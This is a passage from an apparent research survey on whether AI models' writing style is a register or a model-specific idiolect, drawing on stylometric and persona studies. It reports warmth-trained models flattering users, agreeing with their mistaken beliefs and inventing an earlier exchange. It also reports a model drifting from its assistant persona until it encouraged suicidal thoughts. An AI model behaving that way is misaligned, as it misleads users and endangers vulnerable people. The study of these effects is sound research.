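The stylistic benchmark by Milička and colleagues has the most direct evidence on whether an assistant's persona affects its register. GPT-3.5 Turbo did the continuation task with the same parameters under two prompts, the usual short instruction and a leaked copy of the long system prompt OpenAI used for ChatGPT in November 2023, which begins "You are ChatGPT".

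When the researchers grouped models by how far and in which direction they departed from human style, GPT-3.5 with the long prompt was in the same group as GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o rather than with the other version of GPT-3.5. It also ranked near the bottom for closeness to human style in English, although it did relatively well in Czech. Changing the prompt shifted the style fairly uniformly across kinds of text, whereas the difference between GPT-3.5's completion and chat modes on the first two dimensions was mostly in fiction.

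Milička and colleagues discuss the size of the shift but not its direction on each dimension. Readers can look for the directions in the interactive charts in the Czech National Corpus' *Interpretable benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*. Since the long prompt made GPT-3.5 resemble the GPT-4 models, it probably pushed the text towards informational, explicit and non-abstract language, the direction most models took in English. But a similar overall pattern doesn't guarantee the same direction on any single dimension.

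The prompts also differed in more than the persona. The ChatGPT prompt doesn't include an instruction to continue texts, so the researchers had to add one (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček 2025, *AI Brown and AI Koditex*). When they put it before the human text, GPT-3.5 often refused and produced only about half the intended amount, so they moved it to the end. With the short prompt, the instruction was in the system prompt and explicitly asked for a stylistic match and at least five thousand words. A brief request at the end of a long text may simply be a weaker reminder to imitate the style.

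At temperature 1, GPT-3.5 also refused 7.0% of the English texts (about 35 of 500) with the ChatGPT prompt and none with the short one. If the refusals were concentrated in certain genres, removing them would change the average. A cleaner test would keep the continuation instruction and its position the same in both prompts and vary only the description of the assistant.

Commercial character training had no obvious effect in the benchmark. The Claude models all fell in one main cluster, but they were mixed with GPT and Gemini models in no clear order. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* mentions that users particularly praised Claude 3 Opus for its friendly and balanced persona, but a model has little chance to show its persona in a continuation task.

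### The Assistant inside the model

A system prompt can change a model's persona because the model already represents many characters internally. Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted what they call persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Adding such a vector to the activations, a technique known as steering, makes the trait stronger without further training:

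steered activation = original activation + strength × persona vector

Steering can go too far. When Maiya and colleagues steered Llama to be sarcastic and asked it about vaccines, it produced long strings of capitals and hyphenated phrases. GLM 4.5 Air, again the judge, found the character-trained Llama's replies more coherent than the steered ones in 78.4% of comparisons, though it may rate text that resembles its own more highly. Feature counts from heavily steered text would need caution in any case, since an extreme score could come from a breakdown rather than a register.

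Lu and colleagues applied the idea to whole roles. They had three open models play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and answer 240 questions under five prompts for each role. They averaged the activations for each role, then used principal component analysis, which is related to factor analysis, to find the main directions in which the roles differ.

In all three models, the first component had professional roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant near one end, and roles such as bard, trickster and ghost near the other. The default Assistant was almost at the professional extreme. It was somewhere in the middle on the other leading components. One of these, in Gemma, ran from informal roles such as bartender and podcaster to systematic ones such as theorist and summariser.

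From this, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant axis:

Assistant axis = average activation as the default Assistant − average activation in the other roles

Steering a model away from the Assistant end made it more likely to take on other identities, and stronger steering often made it speak in a mystical, theatrical way. The axis also exists in base models, where its Assistant end is associated with helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. This fits the view that the Assistant is partly a blend of professionals who appear in the pretraining text.

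Evaluators and reviewers assess things and report on them. If the model uses the same grammar in these roles as people do, steering towards the Assistant should make a text more informational on the first dimension and less narrative on the second. This is only an inference from the names of the roles. In ordinary chat replies, the components of this persona space explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably relates to the content and syntax of the reply. Many of the features that register analysts count may therefore vary independently of the persona.

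In one conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted steadily away from the Assistant end of the axis and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping activations within a normal range along the axis reduced such responses. This drift is a reason for studies of chat logs to score early and late replies separately, at least in emotional conversations.

### Training for warmth

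The strongest evidence that a change of manner can affect content comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer but keep the same content. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

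Their measure of warmth works much like a register analyst's inference from language to relationship. GPT-2, an early language model, estimates how probable a text is after phrases such as "My friend said" and after phrases such as "The stranger said":

warmth = log probability after a close relationship − log probability after a distant one

Scores rose sharply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off. Human raters also found the trained models' replies warmer.

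The researchers next asked each original model and its warm version questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rate was, averaged over models and tasks.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
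| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and deference or admiration towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a mistaken belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Several of these averages are below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the study's abstract, so the averages are the safer guide to a typical case.

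Several checks make it unlikely that fine-tuning simply damaged the models. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for one decline in Llama 8B, and refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but controlling for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Fine-tuning three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style produced changes in the error rate ranging from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease.

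*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025 preprint) includes the full rewriting instructions, which call for contractions, an inclusive "we", personal language and a relaxed, conversational style. These features, and the "you" that reassurance normally contains, should make the warm models score higher than the originals on Biber's first dimension, although the study did not count the features. The warm models may still not sound like people chatting, because the instructions also limit fillers such as "oh" and "you know".

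Other instructions told GPT-4o to express empathy, provide reassurance, and acknowledge and validate the user's feelings. A model trained on thousands of such replies might learn to validate beliefs as well as feelings, which would explain why the warm models did worse when users were sad or mistaken. In that case, the contractions may be harmless. A researcher could test this by training one copy of a model on replies with only the informal grammar and another on replies that reassure the user in formal prose.

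Some sample replies show how hard it is to separate manner from content. Asked whether vegetarian products commonly contain hidden meat, the warm Llama 70B praised the question, then replied that many can "sneak in hidden meat ingredients". On the Oxford Internet Institute's web page of the same title (2026), a warm model calls coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack, where most models would dismiss the idea that it helps. The warm Mistral model apologised for "the mix-up earlier" before answering a trivia question, although the question as printed mentions no earlier exchange. The rewriting instructions had called for a tone that suggests ongoing rapport, and the model seems to have made up an earlier exchange to fit that tone.

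According to the preprint, putting similar instructions in a system prompt also increased errors in the two models tested, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning.

### One reply, rewritten for warmth

Suppose a user has left cooked rice out overnight and thinks it will be fine if they reheat it. These two replies are invented, and each has 40 words:

> Cooked rice is unsafe after a night at room temperature because bacteria grow in it and produce a toxin. Reheating kills the bacteria but doesn't destroy the toxin, so the rice can still upset the stomach.

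> I'm afraid your rice isn't safe after a night at room temperature. Bacteria grow in it and produce a toxin. If you reheat it, you'll kill the bacteria, but you won't destroy the toxin, and it can upset your stomach.

The table gives six features of Biber's first dimension, standardised with his means and standard deviations.

| Feature | Plain reply: count | z-score | Warm reply: count | z-score |
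|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-tense verbs | 5 | 1.4 | 5 | 1.4 |
| Second-person pronouns | 0 | −0.7 | 5 | 8.3 |
| First-person pronouns | 0 | −1.0 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Contractions | 0 | −0.7 | 4 | 4.7 |
| Nouns (negative loading) | 14 | 4.8 | 9 | 1.3 |
| Prepositions (negative loading) | 4 | −0.4 | 3 | −1.4 |

On these features, the total rises from about −5 to about 14. Most of the increase comes from "you", "your" and the contractions. Some comes from the drop in nouns, because "you" replaces "heat" as the subject and the oven and microwave are no longer mentioned. Texts this short exaggerate the change, but a model that made the same substitutions in every reply would clearly move towards the involved end.

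Yet the warm reply, despite its conversational tone, has the same communicative function as the plain one, which is to inform. Both tell the user that the rice is unsafe and explain why reheating won't help. "I'm afraid" softens the news without changing it. Neither reply asks for information, offers anything or leaves the user a decision to discuss.

The function can also change while the grammar stays much the same. "You're right, it's fine if you reheat it properly" has the same pronouns and contractions as the warm reply, but it confirms the user's mistake instead of correcting it. A rise in the involved score after warmth training could therefore come from kind corrections or from flattery.

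The opposite case is a reply that starts a real exchange but has few involved features. "Did the children eat any of the rice?" needs an answer, and that answer might show that the user needs medical help rather than advice about leftovers. The question contains no "you" and no contraction, and Biber doesn't count yes-no questions. An assistant could become much more interactive by asking such questions and still score only slightly higher on the involved scale.

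A study of character training should record what each sentence does, such as inform, advise, ask, reassure or agree, as well as its grammar. Training that changes only the pronouns and contractions has changed the assistant's tone. If the model also starts to ask questions before it advises, or to agree where it used to correct, its relationship with the user has changed too.

### A friendly and a direct guide

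Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Style*, tested how people respond to such differences. Participants had eight minutes to find an embassy on a map of an unfamiliar city. Of the 470, 155 got directions from a friendly chatbot, 157 from a direct one, and 158 clicked through written instructions without a chatbot. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and differed only in their system prompts, which gave the same route.

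| Outcome | Friendly chatbot | Direct chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the communication (scale of 19 to 133) | 101.9 | 95.9 |
| Participants who found the embassy | 76% | 62% |

The style explained only about 3% of the variation in satisfaction, and it had no significant effect on how natural and human-like people found the conversation. If friendliness raised the involved score, users apparently didn't find the result closer to human talk.

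Its effect on that score is also harder to predict than for the rice. Encouragement and politeness would probably bring more "you" and fewer nouns. But the friendly chatbot also occasionally mentioned nearby landmarks, and descriptions of places tend to contain many nouns and prepositions.

The friendly chatbot also repeated instructions when a participant seemed confused. That may help a person who has taken a wrong turn whatever the tone, so the difference in success can't be credited to warmth alone. Testing a curt version that repeated instructions just as readily would have separated the effect of tone from the effect of repetition.

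Participants hardly changed their own style to match either chatbot. They did not write longer messages to the friendly chatbot than to the direct one, and their overall style did not measurably converge with the chatbot's. Some individual features varied together between chatbot and participant. Their use of personal pronouns had a correlation of 0.46 in the direct condition, but no reliable correlation in the friendly condition.

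The group without a chatbot found the embassy most often. Derner and colleagues suggest that questioning a chatbot and reading its replies took time and attention that the written steps did not require. They caution that the map was visible throughout, so the result may not extend to tasks where people have to ask for the information.

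## Is the assistant's voice a register or one speaker's habit?

The assistant's voice is partly a register and partly one speaker's habit. Models released around the same time share many features of style, and each also has its own habits, which it keeps across topics. But the shared style has shifted within two years while the chat situation has hardly changed, so the situation alone can't explain that style. A modest amount of further training can also replace much of a model's usual manner.

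### Three readings

The first reading is that assistants use a new register, with grammar suited to answering typed requests from strangers. The second is that each model has an idiolect that persists across tasks. The third is that the voice is only a default, which a model uses when nothing in its instructions or training calls for another. The readings lead to different predictions.

| Test | A register | An idiolect | A replaceable default |
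|---|---|---|---|
| Several models answer the same request | similar grammar | different grammar | no prediction |
| One model writes in several situations | grammar changes to suit each one | the same habits recur | habits recur where instructions are weak |
| A model gets examples or further training in another style | changes if the examples signal a new situation | habits persist | habits disappear |

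For people, the situation predicts where a text will fall on the dimensions better than the writer does, at least in one comparison. *Author and register as sources of variation* describes an experiment in which 200 Czech authors wrote letters for the same four scenarios. *Register versus idiolect variation*, a set of slides apparently from the same project, reports that two texts by the same author differed by an average of 1.460 on the Czech dimensions, while two texts for the same scenario differed by 1.096. Gracheva likewise found that register explained much of the variation in her texts, while age and gender did not predict the variation within a register.

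The equivalent experiment for assistants would have many models write in many situations and compare the same two distances. The closest study so far is by Nieth and colleagues, who designed it to answer a different question.

### Seven models in five registers

Nieth and colleagues tested how closely seven instruction-tuned models match human grammar in conversation, academic introductions, wikiHow articles, short stories and BBC news. The models were Apertus 70B, Llama 3 (8B and 70B), Qwen 3 (8B and 32B) and Gemma 3 (12B and 27B), where "B" stands for billions of parameters. Each sample contained 600 texts.

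The main prompts described a situation and included none of the human text used for comparison. For stories, the prompt described the model as a participant in an online writing forum and included another member's story idea. The model had to infer how people write there, which is harder than continuing a human text.

To compare whole sets of texts, the researchers used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Each text becomes a list of 67 standardised rates, one for each of Biber's features, and a formula turns the distance between two lists into a similarity:

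similarity of two texts = exp(−distance² ÷ 2σ²)

Texts with identical rates have a similarity of 1, and the value falls towards 0 as they diverge. The constant σ controls how fast it falls, and the researchers set it from the typical distance between human texts in the register. They then calculated:

MMD² = average similarity among human texts + average similarity among the model's texts − 2 × average similarity between a human text and a model's text

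If the model writes as people do, a human text resembles the model's texts as much as it resembles other human texts, and MMD² is close to zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 between human texts, 0.70 between the model's texts, and 0.62 between a human text and a model text. Then MMD² is 0.60 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.62, or 0.06. MMD² also rises when the model's texts vary too little. If every text a model wrote had exactly the average human rates, the three averages might be 0.60, 1.00 and 0.75, which gives 0.10, although a comparison of mean rates would find no difference.

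Even two sets of human texts differ a little by chance. To measure this, the researchers repeatedly drew pairs of 600-text samples from the human collections, and the upper limit of the expected difference was about 0.0025 in every register. Every model differed from the human texts by more than that in every register. The Qwen models were closest to the human texts in conversation, stories and news, and Apertus was closest in academic introductions and how-to articles. Larger models were not always closer, and Qwen 8B did better than much larger models in several registers.

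Models from the same family wrote alike, even when one had almost nine times as many parameters as the other, and the Gemma models differed a great deal from all the rest. The idiolect reading predicts this if we count a family as one speaker, but the register reading doesn't, because every model got the same description of the same situation. It is unclear why models in a family write alike, as the families differ in their data, architecture and training methods. The Qwen and Gemma models also learned partly from larger "teacher" models, so both models in each family may have picked up a teacher's habits.

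The models' texts varied less than human texts in four of the five registers, which also fits a single speaker. Nieth and colleagues measured this by adding up the variances of the 67 features. The total is about 67 for human texts because standardisation gives each feature a variance of 1. But many people wrote the human stories and articles, whereas one model wrote each artificial set, so a fairer test would compare the model with 600 stories by one novelist. The pattern also has exceptions, since Apertus and Llama 8B wrote academic introductions that were as varied as people's.

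Conversation was the only register in which the models' texts varied more than human ones. The standardisation may explain this. People chatting at home hardly ever say "the friend to whom I spoke", but all seven models used such constructions more often than people did. When a feature is that rare in human speech, a few extra cases produce very large standardised scores, and so a large variance.

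### Is the default close to a how-to article?

The models' conversations differed from the human baseline much more than their wikiHow articles did. One explanation is that an assistant's default voice resembles instructional web text, which suits a how-to article but not small talk. That would make sense for a system often used to explain things. However, the comparison between registers is only approximate, because Nieth and colleagues standardised the features and set σ separately for each register.

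The feature counts don't fit this explanation well, because the models' excess of nouns, nominalisations and long words also appears in their how-to articles. If wikiHow were their natural style, they should not use these features more than its human writers do. The models imitated how-to articles better than conversations, but a simple classifier using only the 67 features could still tell their articles from human ones with 92.0% accuracy, compared with 98.8% for conversations.

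The prompts may account for some of the gap. For a how-to article, the model received the title and headline of a real one, which gave it some of the human author's wording. For a conversation, it received the place, the topics and facts about the speakers, such as their ages, jobs and dialects, and had to write a script with labels like "Speaker_1". Those instructions could reasonably mean readable dialogue rather than a transcript of people talking over each other. Four alternative versions of the conversation prompt hardly affected the ranking of the models, but they varied the order, tone and phrasing of the instructions rather than the task.

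Pretraining exposure could also explain the result. The wikiHow articles come from a public website, while researchers have to request access to the conversation corpus. The training data may contain thousands of how-to articles, perhaps even the ones in the test, but few transcripts of family conversations. In that case, the result would reflect how well the models had learned each register, not which style they default to.

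A direct test would place all the texts on one scale and check whether a model's attempt at conversation is closer to human how-to articles than to human conversation. Nieth and colleagues compared each model only with human texts of the same register, so the idea that the models' default voice is close to instructional web text is still a guess. The models' excess of nouns and long words suggests that their default is somewhat more formal than that.

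### Three examples or two thousand

If the assistant's voice is a replaceable default, examples of the desired register should change it. Nieth and colleagues added one, two or three human texts to the prompt, from the right register but with different content. This usually brought the models' output only slightly closer to human writing. The exception was Llama 8B, whose stories and news had been especially far from human writing and came much closer with examples. In conversation, one example helped Llama 8B more than two or three did. No model reached the human range with any number of examples.

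Imitating a particular person is also hard for models. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), models received samples of an ordinary writer's work and had to write something new in the same style. They partly succeeded with news articles and emails but did worse on blogs and forum posts, where people write more informally. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) had six models write reviews in the style of individual reviewers. Each model's reviews formed a separate cluster on a map of the texts, so the models kept some of their own style while imitating someone else's. Reviews from four of the six, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, were further from the human reviews and less varied than those from the other two. The map was made with *t*-SNE, which can exaggerate the gaps between clusters, but the result still favours the idiolect reading.

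Further training has a much larger effect. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, compared 11,000 human tweets on controversial subjects with tweets by GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and two small Llama models. Each model wrote from a short description of a human tweet's topic and stance, with an instruction to use a "casual, social media style". The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the models on either 800 or 2,000 real tweets about random topics and repeated the task. (They call the untrained copies "base models", but these are ordinary instruction-tuned chat models.)

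The table gives effect sizes for GPT-4o. Each is the chance that a randomly chosen AI tweet has more of the feature than a randomly chosen human tweet, minus the chance that it has less, so zero means no consistent difference.

| Feature | Ordinary GPT-4o | GPT-4o fine-tuned on tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Contractions | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| Adverbs | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Verbs of thought | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Present-tense verbs | 0.24 | 0.05 |
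| First-person pronouns | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Adjectives before nouns | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Nominalisations | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Emoji | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Hashtags | 0.26 | −0.29 |

After fine-tuning, all the grammatical differences in the table were negligible, which the researchers define as an effect below 0.1. The training tweets were about other subjects, so the model must have learned a way of writing, not just content. It did overcorrect on hashtags, going from too many to too few. Fine-tuning cost between three cents and 26 dollars per model, so these habits are shallow and cheap to remove, at least for one kind of text.

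When told to be casual, the ordinary model, GPT-4o, was too casual. It used more contractions, verbs of thought and first-person pronouns than real Twitter users, all of which raise a text's score on Biber's involved dimension. A model that used one noun-heavy idiolect everywhere would have erred in the opposite direction. GPT-4o did use slightly too many nominalisations and adjectives, which fits its usual style, but the instruction clearly changed most of the other features. This supports the third reading, though a prompt may replace the default with an exaggerated version of the register it names.

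Dawkins and colleagues did not check whether fine-tuning changed the models' ordinary replies. It would suggest that training had given a model a new idiolect if, after training on tweets, it answered a question about tax like a Twitter user, and that it had learned another register if it went back to its old voice when not asked for a tweet. The two kinds of evidence in this section are also hard to compare directly, because the models were given three examples in one case and 800 in the other, and the studies used different registers and mostly different models.

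### Twelve models on the same prompts

The linguist Karolina Rudnicka first argued that models have idiolects in Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style*. She used Burrows's Delta, a standard method for settling disputed authorship that measures how much two sets of texts differ in their rates of common words. A random tenth of ChatGPT's texts about diabetes had a distance of 0.92 from all of ChatGPT's texts on the subject and 1.49 from Gemini's. A tenth of Gemini's had a distance of 0.84 from Gemini's and 1.45 from ChatGPT's. ChatGPT wrote "glucose" more than twice as often as "sugar", and Gemini did the reverse.

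These numbers show that the two chatbots differed. But each sample came from the collection it matched, and all the texts were about one disease, so the numbers can't show that either chatbot keeps its habits in other situations.

*Beyond "AI Language"* (Rudnicka and Juzek, 2026), a larger study, used texts from six models in a 2024 dataset and added responses to the same prompts from six newer models. The prompts covered climate, global warming, maths anxiety and health misinformation, and each newer model produced up to 1,000 texts per topic. The table shows how often the newer models used contractions in the texts on health misinformation, converted here to rates per 1,000 words.

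| Model | All contractions | Negatives ("don't") | "Is" or "has" ("it's") | "Are" ("you're") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.6 | 14.5 | 9.2 | 4.5 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 7.5 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.9 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 2.3 | 0.2 | 2.0 | below 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 | below 0.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 25 times as many contractions as GPT-5.4 Mini when answering the same requests. That gap alone would put the two models about 1.6 points apart on Biber's first dimension. If the register followed entirely from the situation, models answering the same requests should not differ this much.

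The differences were also stable. Rudnicka and Juzek ran an older Mistral model twice more with new random seeds, and both runs landed in almost the same place on their map of common-word frequencies, not far from the 2024 texts. But a model that writes consistently on one task may still write differently on another. The contraction counts and the map cover only health misinformation, and every text is a short answer to an essay-like prompt.

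The same study contains strong evidence for a shared style. The main direction on the map (37.6% of the variation) separated older models from newer ones better than it separated families. Older models used "and", "individuals", "significant", "promoting" and abstract nouns more often, while newer models used more of "because", "is", "do", "not", "but" and "truth". Rudnicka and Juzek describe this as a move from formal, nominalised prose to something more direct and argumentative. They treat Mistral Nemo as an exception because it fell on the older side even though they generated its texts in 2026. But Mistral released the model in mid-2024, so it is not an exception by release date.

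This result seems to conflict with the family clusters that Nieth and colleagues found, but each family in their study consisted of closely related models of similar age, so the study can't separate family from generation. Among the models from different years that Rudnicka and Juzek compared, family is a much weaker guide to style. Claude Haiku's rate of contractions rose twelvefold between the version in the 2024 dataset and Haiku 4.5, which suggests that a model's idiolect may not carry over to its successor.

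The change between generations is also the best argument against explaining the shared style purely by the situation, because the models answered the same prompts with the same system prompt in both years. Milička and colleagues found that most models moved in the same direction away from human English. This agreement across companies looks like a register, but it can also arise because companies buy similar data, copy each other's methods or train on each other's output. Rudnicka and Juzek suggest shared data providers as a possible cause. A supporter of the register reading could reply that developers are gradually learning what suits a chat, as writers of newspapers and emails once had to. That is plausible, but it requires evidence that the new features serve readers better.

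Rudnicka and Juzek also compared the models with people, using opinion posts from Reddit and news articles from Reuters. Individual people varied more than individual models, and they also differed more from each other. The human texts did not answer the same prompts, so the comparison is only a rough guide. It suggests how a common "AI language" and separate idiolects can both be real, because the models differ from each other, but less than people do.

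### Which habits carry over to other tasks?

A speaker's idiolect has to persist when the situation changes. Studies that identify models from their text offer the best test of this, because a researcher can train a classifier on replies to one kind of request and test it on replies to another. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) first showed that a classifier was 97.1% accurate at identifying which of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek had written a text. They then trained a classifier on four smaller instruction-tuned models' replies to largely synthetic prompts and tested it on the models' replies to real users' messages from WildChat. It was right 92.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Instructions to write one short paragraph or to avoid formatting lowered accuracy only slightly.

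*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) broke the results down by task. The study used one model from each of eight families, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1, and tested the classifier on prompts that were not in its training data.

| Task | Correct identifications (12.5% by chance) |
|---|---|
| Argument or advice | 95.3% |
| Creative writing | 87.8% |
| Explanation | 84.7% |
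| Combining several sources | 39.4% |
| Rewriting | 35.9% |

The assistant's habits carry over from one open-ended task to another, as we would expect of an idiolect, one speaker's way of using language. They fade when the user supplies the material, but that need not count against the idiolect reading, since a human copy-editor's personal style would also be hard to find in a letter they had corrected.

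But much of what identifies a model is its vocabulary, which Biber's features mostly ignore. Modarres and colleagues identified the model 80.1% of the time from words and short strings of letters in unaltered text, compared with 60.7% from features based on grammar and vocabulary statistics. Sun and colleagues found that shuffling the words of a reply barely reduced their classifier's accuracy, so the classifier can't have depended much on sentence structure. Two assistants could differ greatly in the words they use most and still score nearly the same on all six dimensions.

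Some grammatical habits do seem to cross registers. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (McGovern, Stureborg et al., 2024) found small differences in how often models use particular words and parts of speech, and these persisted across different domains of text. The dimension that separated ChatGPT's essays and encyclopedia pages from human ones is another sign of such habits, but because it was found in a single model, it can't distinguish that model's idiolect from a style that all models share.

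Some of these habits may have no communicative purpose. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained models on identical data and could still tell their texts apart, even when only the random seed differed. The seed is unrelated to the reader or the request, so differences that come from such accidents of training are better described as idiolect than as register.

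Rewriting a passage may remove the marks of the particular model that wrote it and leave those of models in general. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026), a classifier identified which of seven models had written a passage 98.7% of the time. After a rewriting step called style transfer, it was right only 29.0% of the time, but the evidence that separated the passages from a human comparison set could remain. If a language model did the rewriting, though, it may have added some of the general marks itself.

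The pattern is similar when models revise a user's text. Their individual habits seem to become less noticeable, but their shared tendency toward impersonal prose is still visible. For example, three different models all cut pronouns from student essays.

### An idiolect can consist of small register choices

In linguistics, register and idiolect are less distinct than they sound. Grieve (2023), in *Register variation explains stylometric authorship analysis*, cites Bernard Bloch, who introduced the term "idiolect" in 1948. Bloch limited it to what one speaker could say at one time to one other person, because people talk differently to different listeners. Grieve argues that methods for identifying authors work mainly because authors write in subtly different registers, even when they have the same job.

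To test this, Grieve compared 130 newspaper columns by William Hague with 130 by Charles Moore. Both are conservative British columnists of similar age and background, and both were writing for the *Daily Telegraph*. He ran a standard authorship analysis on common words and a multidimensional analysis on grammatical features. Both analyses distinguished the two writers, and the underlying patterns were nearly the same. What looked like personal habit could therefore have a functional explanation, in that each man approached column writing a little differently.

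By Grieve's argument, two assistant models could differ because each treats the same request as a slightly different occasion. One might answer a question about vaccines as if talking to the person who asked, and the other as if writing a leaflet. The difference would be specific to the model, but the features would still make sense together. The argument also allows for a default, since further training could change which occasion the model takes a request to be.

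Both readings can be true of a voice as a whole, but they give different explanations for particular features. The contraction counts may include an example of each. Claude Haiku 4.5 used many contractions of every common type, including forms such as "you're" and "we're" that can address or include the reader. If its replies also contain more questions and more uses of "you" than other models' replies, its contractions are probably part of a conversational approach to the task. Rudnicka and Juzek did not report those counts, but anyone with the texts could check them.

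Gemini 3 Flash's contractions are harder to explain this way. About 87% of them were negatives such as "don't", and it rarely shortened "it is" to "it's". Most of the other models did the opposite. Both forms are informal, and no obvious feature of a chat would favor one over the other. Unless someone finds a purpose for this preference, it looks like a habit.
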